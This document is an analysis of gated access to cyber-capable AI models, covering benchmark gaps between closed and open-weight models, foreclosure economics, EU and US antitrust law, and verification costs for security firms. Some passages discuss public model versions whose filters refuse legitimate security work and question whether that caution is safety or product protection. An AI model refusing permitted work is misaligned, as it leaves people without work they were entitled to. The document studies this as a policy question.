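Besanson's comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.7 made sense in April, when the restricted model was different from the public one and stronger. Since June, the public version, Fable, and the restricted version, Mythos, have shared the same underlying model. A laboratory that tested both with the safeguards off would find a τ of zero, even though those safeguards would still stop a security engineer with an ordinary account from working.

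The test should therefore use each model as customers receive it and count a refusal as a failure. Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, so τ may be close to 1 for writing exploits, though it may be close to 0 for ordinary programming. The same goes for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with and without Daybreak Red.

An excluded firm can also look elsewhere, and its real disadvantage is the distance to the best substitute it can get. There are four kinds to check:

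- Generally available models, with their safeguards on. They are the easiest substitute to obtain and the weakest for offensive work.
- Models from another provider whose gate the firm can pass. Digital Today reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4% on its hardest tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. On those tasks, a firm with unrestricted use of GPT-5.5 lost nothing by missing Glasswing.
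- Open-weight models, which have no gate. A firm needs only the hardware to run them or a hosting company that will.
- Human experts. A firm without the model can still do the work, but more slowly. GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes 22 seconds that AISI thought might take an expert 12 hours.

The advantage also depends on the client. Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the AI-run attacks observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A firm that tests small businesses can find these with an ordinary tool, while one that tests web browsers probably needs the strongest model it can get.

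### Kimi K3 and the open-weight alternative

The most detailed public comparison of open-weight and closed models on attack tasks is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July, days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights.

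ExploitBench, one of two tests used to evaluate Kimi K3, is a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to build an exploit from each flaw and earns credit for each stage, from reproducing a crash up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for cyber work. The top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

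The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Applying Besanson's formula to the results, with Kimi K3 in place of the general model, gives four different values of τ:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models | τ |
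|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 0.58 |
| Tasks ending in full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | 1.00 |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 0.40 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 0.83–0.86 |

The models are the same in every row, so the spread from 0.40 to 1 comes entirely from the choice of measure. Besanson concedes that the size of τ depends on the benchmark. An assessor should pick the measure closest to what the excluded firm sells. If its clients pay for proof that an intruder could take over their systems, the relevant row is full code execution, where Kimi K3 was no substitute. Partial progress has value if they pay for a list of weak points.

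The closed models ran with their safeguards disabled, so their scores approximate what a verified user in a high tier gets and overstate what the public gets. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks despite its own safeguards. Although it scored lower, it may already have been the best tool for exploit work available in July to someone with only an ordinary account.

The evidence is also limited. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern one piece of software, and AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route to the goal. Success there shows that a model can attack a small, weakly protected company, but not that it could attack a bank.

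The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's weak cyber results may be due to distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. If so, the restrictions may lengthen the lead they protect, because developers can't easily copy exploit-writing skill from a model that won't write exploits for them. Nobody has yet tested this.

### How long the lead lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in months, by finding the closed model that an open-weight model currently equals and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, equalled closed models from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

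Other groups find similar figures. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives that estimate for the research group Epoch AI, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The Decoder cites a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks that found a lag of 5.7 months. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, gives one example. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench suite at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks early in 2026, and Kimi K3 did so in the summer. The lag in general ability is shorter, at an average of four months since January according to Epoch AI.

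Lyptus also makes it possible to turn a lag into a tier gap. It expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need, and finds that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models are L months behind and ability doubles every D months, then

τ = 1 − 2^(−L ÷ D)

With D at 5.7, a lag of four months gives a τ of 0.39, a lag of 5.7 months gives 0.50, and a lag of seven months gives 0.57. Even a lag of a few months therefore puts τ at or above the top of Besanson's range. The gap can last even though each capability spreads within months, because under this formula τ does not shrink as long as the leaders keep improving at the same rate and the followers stay the same number of months behind.

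Lyptus's data end with models from February 2026, just before a jump in capabilities. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks combined. In July, AISI warned that its estimate of how far open models lag could not show whether they would make the same jump.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and its weights in November, about four and five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger protection than The Last Ones. It did so even though Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from the training data before publishing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

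By then the leading models had improved further. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed Zero Energy, the network that AISI ranks as its hardest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models beat it in every completed run, again with their safeguards off. Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal, so the models had to find their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same, while the models that anyone can download have become more capable.

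On 2 June, Anthropic expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI had published GPT-5.5's results about a month before that forecast, and the first open-weight equal arrived in November, slightly ahead of the window. The rest of the forecast is still open, because only two companies have matched Mythos on the three simulated networks, and parity there does not establish parity in all security work.

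The effect on a firm without access depends on how long it has to wait. A two-week wait for approval does it little harm. If a new testing firm has to wait out the one-year rule for Red Team Access, open models will probably match, within that year, the restricted models that existed when it started. But its approved competitors get new models as they are released, so throughout the year the firm will be working with the equivalent of a model they had about six months earlier.

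### Equal scores, unequal products

A firm that switches to an open-weight model does not automatically get an equal service. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, argues that customers usually buy an assembled service rather than a bare model. Established providers keep customers through bundled products, the cost of switching, serving capacity and the trust that comes with a contract.

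Kimi K3's listed price was roughly half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used many more tokens per answer, so running the same set of evaluations cost only 29% less. It also produced text less than half as fast. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers when demand exceeded its capacity. Few testing firms could avoid that bottleneck by running the model on their own machines, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters.

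Open-weight models have an advantage in security work because a firm can host them itself and send nothing to the provider. This avoids the conflict between client confidentiality and the data retention that Anthropic normally requires. AISI also found the older open models cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A consultancy doing routine assessments for cautious clients could reasonably prefer the weaker model.

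### What the gated users achieved

According to Anthropic, the partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. That is an average of about 200 for each of the roughly 50 partners over about eight weeks. The total shows that they used the model heavily, but it can't be used to measure their advantage, because there is no count of what the same teams would have found with a generally available model.

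Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries, and Anthropic wrote in June that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. In early November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

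The overall fix rate of 0.6% (217 of 37,966 findings) understates the project's usefulness, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in September, only 2,096 of which were listed as reported to maintainers. Among the findings public in November, about 3% had been fixed. That is still low, and some reports waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service.

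KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software and omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The 217 fixes are therefore a minimum for the whole project. They are a poor measure of the benefit to the partners, most of which would come from making their own software safer.

Safer software may not bring in more sales, because buyers rarely see the flaws a supplier has removed. Admission to the project is easier to advertise. On its sales page *Glasswing*, Tanium, a partner that sells IT management software, says it is testing Mythos on its own code and invites visitors to book a product demonstration. The page shows a partner using its access for marketing, but not how many customers it won.

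Better evidence would come from the firms' own records of bids won, prices charged and hours spent per test. An assessor could compare approved and unapproved firms over the same months, before and after the approved firms were admitted. Refused applicants make a poor comparison group because Anthropic chooses firms with proven skill, and those firms might have grown faster anyway. Firms in the backlog for Red Team Access would be a better one, provided that their delay depends more on when they applied than on how good they are.

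## Whether the gate shuts out competitors

Restricting access to a model forecloses competition only if firms without it stop being serious competitors, and if this happens to enough firms that customers pay more or choose among fewer suppliers. A disadvantage alone is not enough, because a testing firm can work with a weaker model for six months and still keep its clients.

A gate could shut out security firms whose rivals have access, software firms whose rivals have access, and firms that compete with the provider's own security products. Each group would lose something different, and the last is the only one the provider has a direct commercial motive to exclude.

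### What each group loses

Security firms without access lose a tool of their trade. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. It described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. ABI Research concluded that limited access would reinforce the advantages that large security and software companies already had.

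An example with invented costs shows how an unapproved firm could lose work. Suppose a test takes 100 hours at $150 an hour, or $15,000. The gated model cuts the work to 60 hours and adds $2,000 in usage fees, so an approved firm's cost falls to $11,000. If that firm bids $13,000, an unapproved firm can match the bid only at a loss. But if the unapproved firm can run an open-weight model that cuts the work to 75 hours and adds $500 in computing costs, its total cost is $11,750 and it can match the bid at a profit.

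The client in this example pays less than before. A gate can hurt the firms it excludes without harming competition if several hundred approved firms bid against one another. The risk to competition is greater in small specialities, such as testing the control systems of power plants, where only a handful of firms may have the necessary access tier.

Early admission can also protect a firm from disruptions that affect others. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview when a US export order shut off other versions in June.

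Software firms use Mythos to repair their own products, so firms without access take longer to do so. Madhavi Singh, a competition scholar at Yale, gives the example of Google, which could use Mythos to secure its browser while competitors could not. If attackers later get a similar model, the competitors' products will contain more unrepaired flaws. Shared code reduces this effect, because several rival browsers are built on Google's open-source Chromium project and receive its fixes.

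This disadvantage has also shrunk since August, when Anthropic let Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. An excluded software company that bought the plan could start scanning about four and a half months after the first Glasswing partners. It might still be behind on repairs, but it now had the means to find the flaws.

Singh also worries that partners might use the model to improve their commercial products. Glasswing partners received the model only for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but a general-purpose model could help with other work too. Competitors could not see such misuse, though Anthropic could look for it in its usage records.

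Companies that compete with Claude Security, or with OpenAI's Daybreak plugin, face a harder problem because they buy an essential input from a competitor. A Claude Security scan returns a list of flaws with a category, severity rating, confidence rating and suggested fix for each, which is most of what an independent code scanner sells. When Anthropic added Mythos 5 to the product on 21 August, it was working with selected partners to build the model into their tools and invited other developers to register their interest. In October it was still not reviewing applications for customer products, so developers outside the partner group were at least six weeks behind.

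Price may matter more than the delay. Anthropic adds no separate fee for Claude Security, so a scan that uses $2,000 of tokens costs the customer $2,000. A rival that pays the same token price and spends $300 per scan on its own staff and software must charge at least $2,300 to cover its costs. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze, in which a company sells an input to its rivals and prices its own finished product too low for equally efficient rivals to cover their costs. A rival could avoid this by using fewer tokens or a cheaper model. Claude Security was still in beta in August, so its pricing may change. An official investigating a complaint should compare the token price with the price of Claude Security before examining the admission rules.

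### When a provider gains by serving rivals badly

Besanson models a provider that sells access to its AI model and also sells an application built on it. Other developers buy access and compete with that application. The provider first sets the access price and the quality of service each developer gets, including speed, usage limits and features. Developers then decide whether to build on the model, how much effort to put into their applications and what to charge. Finally, consumers choose an application.

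The quality of each application is a weighted average of the model service, q, and the developer's own effort, e:

Q = α·q + (1 − α)·e

Worse service makes a rival's application worse, which sends some of its customers to the provider's application. It also makes the model less attractive to build on, so some developers leave and stop paying for access. The provider serves its own application better than its rivals' when the gain exceeds the loss:

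α·m·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] > p·ρ·η ÷ q

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that comes from the model service | 0.8 |
| m | Provider's profit margin on its own application | 0.5 |
| s_U | Market share of the provider's application | 0.4 |
| s | Market share of each rival | 0.05 |
| p | Price of access, in the same units as m | 0.15 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival builds on the model | 0.5 |
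| η | Percentage change in ρ when service quality changes by 1% | 0.5 |
| q | Quality of service that rivals receive, from 0 to 1 | 0.19 |

The left side is the gain, where the term (1 − s_U) comes from customers attracted by a better application and s comes from customers who return when a rival gets worse. The right side is the access revenue at risk.

The values for p, ρ and η are Besanson's baseline, and the market shares are invented. The provider chooses q, so its value follows from the other figures. With infrastructure costs at Besanson's baseline, the provider's best choice satisfies q = p·ρ·η ÷ q − α·m·s_U·s, which gives 0.19.

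The left side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.104, and the right side is 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.20. The provider would lose more in access fees than it gained in customers, so it has no reason to favour its own application.

If the rivals have built their products around this one model and can hardly leave, η might be 0.05. The provider's best q then falls to 0.057 and the right side falls to 0.065, below 0.104. The provider gives its own application service worth 0.096 and gives rivals about 60% of that. With the other figures unchanged, the incentive appears when η is below about 0.13. Besanson considers values of η from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible.

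The inequality is useful for showing which facts matter, but Besanson's estimates for real companies are unreliable. Besanson puts the gap between Google's own service and its rivals' at 0.27, but with the stated values for Google (α of 0.8, m of 0.4 and 20 rivals), the formula can't produce a gap above 0.084, whatever the market shares.

In the model, a provider wins no customers by refusing a company in a market where it does not compete. Anthropic does not sell browsers, so in that market m and s_U are zero, and so is the left side. Refusing a browser maker would only lose it fees. Any commercial reason to refuse would have to come from elsewhere, such as pressure from an admitted competitor.

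### Gating a capability

A gate gives outsiders a less capable model instead of slower service. In Besanson's extension of the model, insiders receive service worth q × (1 + τ) and outsiders receive q, where τ is the tier gap. With a gap of 0.4, an insider builds on service worth 40% more. In Besanson's Proposition 5, the provider's gain from foreclosure rises with τ as long as some customers are excluded, and with the excluded share κ as long as the gated model is better.

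In the model, each excluded rival loses customers, some of whom move to the provider's application. Under the model's assumptions about demand, the lost customers spread across the remaining applications roughly in proportion to market share. A provider with 5% of the scanner market would gain only about 5% of them, and the admitted partners and other firms would take most of the rest.

The proof counts the customers the provider wins by excluding another rival, but does not subtract the fees that this rival would have paid for the better model, or those it may now pay to another provider. The proposition therefore holds best when the provider already sells a popular application and excluded rivals have no other provider to buy from. In April Besanson rated Anthropic's integration into the markets of its cyber customers at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.5 that would count towards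 regulation. The launch of Mythos scans in Claude Security is a reason to revisit that score.

Besanson also claims that these rents last as long as the provider withholds the model, because competition among generally available models does not erode them. This doesn't fit the events of 2026 well, because Anthropic could withhold its own model but could not stop others from supplying an equivalent. OpenAI offered a restricted rival within a week of Glasswing's launch, and by November an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on some tests.

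Anthropic also admitted many more users during the year. Besanson allows for such changes, describing τ and κ as snapshots that an authority should update at each release. Competition has shortened how long each advantage lasts, but new models have kept creating new ones.

Besanson models only one provider and leaves coordinated gating by several to future work. A second provider helps only if it admits firms that the first refuses. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each refuse 300 of 1,000 security firms. If their decisions are independent, about 90 firms can use neither. If both refuse the same firms, perhaps because they ask for the same certificates, all 300 can use neither. An assessor therefore needs to know how many firms both providers refuse, as well as how many each refuses.

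Gates also make it harder to leave a provider. Besanson notes that many businesses now use software that routes requests among several AI models, which weakens any one provider's power over those businesses. But a security company that wants to move its work from Claude to GPT-6 Cyber needs OpenAI's approval first, and OpenAI sets no deadline for deciding. Verification therefore lowers η, which restrained the provider in the worked example. A firm can protect itself by getting approved by both companies before it needs to switch.

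### Setting the harm against the safety benefit

Besanson estimates that the net effect of cyber gating on society is between a loss of $5 billion and a gain of $5 billion a year. This range isn't based on a calculation, and it is useful mainly as an admission that it is unknown whether gating helps or harms society overall.

The gate is worthwhile if the damage it prevents exceeds what it costs excluded firms and their customers. If unrestricted release would cause $10 billion of damage a year and the gate prevents 30% of it, the gate is worth having as long as it costs them less than $3 billion a year. The formula in Besanson's appendix mistakenly adds the damage that the gate fails to prevent instead of subtracting it.

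Once an open-weight equivalent appears, the gate does less harm to excluded firms, because they can use the equivalent, but it also prevents less misuse, because attackers can use it too. A restriction that made sense in April might achieve little by November, even if it also did little harm by then.

### One model in two versions

Economists use the term versioning for selling one product in two forms, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) studied companies that deliberately made a product worse to sell it more cheaply to a second group. Intel, for example, disabled the math coprocessor in its 486 chip and sold the result as the cheaper 486SX. They showed that this practice can leave every customer at least as well off as before.

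Whether the gate shuts out competitors depends on what the company would otherwise have sold. Suppose 100 security engineers would each pay up to $1,000 a month for an unfiltered model, and 300 office workers would each pay up to $200. The filtered version is worth $190 a month to an office worker and $100 to an engineer. A provider selling only the unfiltered version earns most by charging $1,000, which excludes the office workers. If it also sells the filtered version for $190, the office workers get a product, the engineers still pay $1,000, and the provider earns another $57,000 a month.

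With 1,000 office workers, a provider with one version would charge everyone $200. Once it can sell two, it moves the office workers to the $190 version and raises the engineers' price to $1,000. The engineers together pay $80,000 more, the office workers get a slightly worse product, and total welfare falls by $10,000. An official therefore learns little from the existence of two versions. It is more useful to know whether the filtered version reached people who would otherwise have had nothing or replaced something better that they already had.

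Fable 5 mostly fits the favourable case. Before June, the public had no access to any Mythos model, so the filtered version gave ordinary users most of the capabilities of a stronger model. For security engineers, it is less favourable than Intel's case, because anyone could pay more for the better chip, but an engineer who fails verification can't buy Mythos at any price.

A filtered version of a model can also protect the provider's other products. If Fable blocks vulnerability scanning, its customers have more reason to buy Claude Security. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and would divert some legitimate security work. This caution is a reasonable response to an uncertain risk, but at first it is hard to distinguish from product protection. An investigator could check whether the filters block work that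 the provider sells elsewhere but allow equally risky work that it does not sell. If they did so consistently, safety would be a poor explanation for the difference.

### Is Project Glasswing a cartel?

The US Sherman Act treats agreements between companies differently from decisions one company makes alone. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Singh argues in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'* (2026) that the project risks breaching Section 1.

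Singh sees two risks. The partners share technical information and best practices, which could lead them to align their behaviour in the market, and the Justice Department holds that exchanging information can be illegal even without price-fixing. Keeping others out could also be a concerted refusal to deal, in which competitors jointly deny a rival something it needs. Courts treat some of these refusals as illegal "per se", without examining their effects in detail. Singh adds that nobody explained how Anthropic chose the members, which included Google but not OpenAI, Meta or Oracle.

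The refusal argument depends on who decided to refuse access. A supplier that picks its own customers is normally acting alone, even if those customers compete with one another. Singh treats the project as plainly concerted action, but a boycott claim would need evidence that the partners agreed among themselves, or with Anthropic, to keep particular rivals out. A list of members alone is weak evidence of such an agreement, but a message from one security company asking Anthropic to refuse another would be strong evidence.

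Even with an agreement, per se treatment is far from certain. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to apply it automatically to a buying cooperative that had expelled a member. The Court looked for market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. Mythos Preview might have met that description for a few weeks in April, but that argument became weaker once OpenAI offered an equivalent.

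Courts judge most other collaborations under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are considering new guidance on collaborations between competitors, and the technology trade association CCIA (2026) emphasised the rule of reason in its comments to them. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), from a group that favours stronger enforcement, also focused on it. Under that test, Anthropic could point to the flaws that partners found, while opponents could ask whether it needed to exclude so many other defenders to get the same result.

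The antitrust risk of sharing information depends on what companies share. Security teams have long exchanged details of software flaws, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC jointly said that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Discussing prices, customers or unreleased products would be riskier. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. To reduce the risk, Singh wants to use that process to limit what partners share, how long they have exclusive access and what they use the model for. The department issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

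Singh also recalls that OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous, and that the expected harm did not occur. That is a good reason to be wary of a company's own description of a risk. The concern applies less to Mythos, because government testers have since measured what models of this class can do to a simulated company network.

### Can an excluded firm demand access?

A firm that Anthropic or OpenAI refuses would usually be complaining about one company's decision, which in the United States falls under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the section on monopolies. In the leading case, *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon had filled the rival's orders badly to keep its own customers, which is close to the behaviour in Besanson's model. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that even a monopolist generally has no antitrust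 duty to help its competitors.

The Court left a narrow exception, based on *Aspen Skiing* (1985). In that case, the operator of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with a smaller neighbour, although it appeared profitable, and then refused to sell the neighbour tickets even at full retail price. A provider would come closest to this if it supplied a security company for months, launched a competing scanner and then cut the company off without a safety reason. An applicant refused on a first application has no earlier dealings to cite. Any claimant would also have to show that the provider had monopoly power, which is difficult while two companies sell comparable models.

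European law gives excluded firms more room to challenge a refusal. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and the traditional test for a refusal to supply comes from the 1998 *Bronner* case. Houthoff's *Court of Justice clarifies applicability of essential facilities doctrine* lists three conditions: the facility must be indispensable, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition, and the refusal must have no objective justification. Few excluded security firms could show that access is indispensable while substitutes exist.

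The *Android Auto* judgment relaxed that test for platforms built for others to use. The Italian competition authority had fined Google more than €102 million for refusing to make its in-car system work with JuicePass, an app from the energy company Enel that finds charging stations. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), such a refusal can be abusive even if the platform is not indispensable, as long as access would make the app more attractive to consumers. This holds even if the app's developer kept growing without access. A provider therefore could not defeat a complaint simply by showing that the excluded firm was still in business.

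A model that any developer can normally use through an API looks like a platform built for third parties. But Slaughter and May's *The expanding reach of Article 102* (2026) notes that the line between open and closed platforms is still unclear, and that a company may argue that a request for access goes beyond the feature it has opened. An AI provider would argue that it opened only the filtered model.

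Under the judgment, security can justify a refusal, but the Court referred to the security or integrity of the platform itself. A gate mainly protects other people's computers, so it is uncertain whether this justification covers it. The provider could also argue that the gate is objectively necessary. The European Commission's *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026), which announces new guidelines on Article 102, confirms that a dominant company can defend its conduct on that ground.

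The other limit applies when the provider has no safe way to give access yet. Google had no template for electric-car charging apps. The Court held that if a safe template is possible, a dominant company must develop one within a reasonable time, and may charge for it. The closest equivalent in AI is a constrained product, and Anthropic has already built its own, Claude Security. If an authority found Anthropic dominant, the company would struggle to argue that nobody else could safely sell something similar.

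In Europe, the main obstacle to an abuse case is proving dominance. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026) reports that, under the new guidelines, dominance is generally unlikely, though possible, below a 40% market share. Besanson cites an estimate that Anthropic has 32% of business use of language models through APIs, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. An authority could define a narrower market for models that perform authorised attacks, where the shares would probably be higher. The guidelines also cover joint dominance, but two companies competing for the same verified customers would be hard to treat as one.

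### What the agencies did in 2026

No competition agency appears to have brought a case over gated access by early December 2026. Several actions came close enough to cause confusion:

- The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The probe concerns possible harm to consumers, according to Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.
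- Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under Section 1 on 18 September. As Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains, they allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Their complaint relies on executives' public statements, so the case is a warning to providers that discuss common safety rules in public.
- The European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android as its own Gemini. Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants* gives the deadline as July 2027. This is the nearest official action to a duty to share, but it concerns a phone system and no dual-use capability.

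US officials have not decided how they view cooperation on safety. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that a senior official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Companies designing a gate and applicants refused access therefore have no agency precedent to rely on.

### Three conditions for a legitimate gate

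Besanson proposes that authorities presume a gate is a genuine safety measure if the provider publishes the gate's purpose, admits users without discrimination and states a path to release. These conditions are not existing law, but meeting them would also help a provider defend itself in court.

The provider must publish its reason for restricting access before an authority asks for it. The explanation should name the harm and the capability that causes it, so that others can check whether the restriction fits. Both companies have published reasons for their cyber programmes, but they may also have other motives. ABI Research noted that Anthropic was short of computing capacity when it limited Mythos Preview, and that critics saw the launch as part of its business strategy. If scarce capacity explained the restriction, access should have widened as capacity grew, even if the safeguards stayed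 the same.

Non-discriminatory admission requires that everyone with a comparable legitimate need can qualify, and that the provider does not exclude competitors for commercial reasons. Besanson judged in April that Glasswing passed, because its partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI. That judgment was too generous because admitting two giants shows that Anthropic did not exclude every competitor, but not whether small security firms with the same need could qualify. Anthropic's published criteria and open applications have since brought it much closer to meeting the requirement. The weak point is approval for customer products, where Anthropic judges companies that compete with Claude Security. The best evidence would be a comparison of approval rates and waiting times between those companies and applicants that do not compete with it.

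The provider must publish the technical conditions under which it will open the capability more widely, and review them regularly. A promise to expand access when it is safe doesn't meet this standard, because outsiders can't tell when that condition has been met. Anthropic has widened access several times since April, but its stated aim of reaching as many defenders as it safely can sets no measurable threshold. A better commitment would set a test, such as the share of malicious requests a classifier must block and the share of legitimate ones it may block by mistake. It would also state what happens when an open-weight model matches the restricted capability. OpenAI plans to extend reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra to all Blue users, but the plan gives no date or technical condition.

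## What entry costs individuals, researchers and small firms

Independent researchers report many of the flaws that software makers go on to fix, and new security firms often start with one or two people. Denying them access can therefore weaken both security and future competition. A competition case would probably not cover someone who hunts for software flaws at weekends, because excluding that person does not change any company's market share.

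### The cost per tester

Some entry costs are the same for every applicant. A firm of five fills in the same application as a firm of 500, but has fewer people and less income to spread the work over. Other costs, such as background checks, rise with each employee. If F is the yearly fixed cost, c the cost for each tester and n the number of testers, then

cost per tester = F ÷ n + c

Suppose the fixed cost F is $20,000 and the cost per tester c is $6,000. A firm with five testers then pays $10,000 per tester, while a firm with 75, the most that Anthropic allows in Red Team Access, pays about $6,270. The smaller firm pays about 60% more per tester for the same access.

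Current prices change both figures. The cost per tester is far below $6,000, because Anthropic asks a small testing firm for only two certified testers, however many it employs. Certificates therefore belong in F, which varies with the proof the firm offers:

- A recent CVE credit carries no fee, although finding the flaw may take weeks of unpaid work.
- Two certificates, for a firm using the small-firm rule, cost about $3,500. OffSec's *Pricing* lists a course with one exam attempt at $1,749 before discounts, and OffSec sells that bundle for the OSCP, a widely recognised certificate for penetration testers. Experienced testers can pay less by skipping the course, since GIAC charges $999 for its GPEN exam.
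- CREST accreditation costs a firm with revenue under £1 million $12,900 in the first year. According to CREST's *Annual membership options and fee structures*, that consists of $1,800 to apply, $1,850 to join and $9,250 for the cheapest annual membership.

Firms also spend staff time on the application and on security controls, which have no standard price. The table assumes 40 hours of work at $150 an hour, or $6,000, plus $300 per tester for a security key, a background check and software to manage the tester's laptop.

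| Proof offered | Fixed cost, first year | Per tester, 2 testers | Per tester, 5 testers | Per tester, 75 testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE credit | $6,000 | $3,300 | $1,500 | $380 |
| Two OSCP certificates | $9,498 | $5,049 | $2,200 | Not a small firm |
| CREST accreditation | $18,900 | $9,750 | $4,080 | Up to $1,241 |

The last figure is higher than simple division would give, because CREST charges large firms more. Even at CREST's highest listed fees, a firm of 75 pays less than a third as much per tester as a firm of five. The relative gap between small and large firms is wider than the assumed figures suggested, but the cost in dollars is lower. A five-person firm that chose CREST would spend $20,400, less than the price of two of the $15,000 tests in the earlier example. Many firms already hold CREST accreditation because their clients demand it, and for them the verification requirement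 adds almost no cost.

In-house teams have different costs because they must prove that their company has a wider security programme. One accepted proof is a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor checks security controls over several months. Mallette's *How Much Does a SOC 2 Audit Cost?* puts the fee for small and mid-sized organisations at $10,000 to $20,000. (Mallette is Canadian, so these may be Canadian dollars.) A paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year also counts, but a company that needs access now cannot start one in time.

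Waiting for approval also costs money. In the earlier example, a test cost an approved firm $11,000 and a firm using an open-weight model $11,750. A new firm that does one test a month and waits a year to satisfy the small-firm rule therefore spends about $9,000 more. Paying CREST $12,900 to avoid the wait would make sense only if the firm did at least 18 tests in the year, or if accreditation also brought in clients.

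Individuals pay the full cost themselves. One OpenAI applicant was paying $100 a month for a subscription and had bought a €94 security key, or roughly $1,300 in the first year. At Anthropic, subscribers to the basic Pro plan must buy usage credits to run Mythos. Someone who earns bounties can treat these costs as a business expense, but a student can't.

### Rules that exclude whole categories

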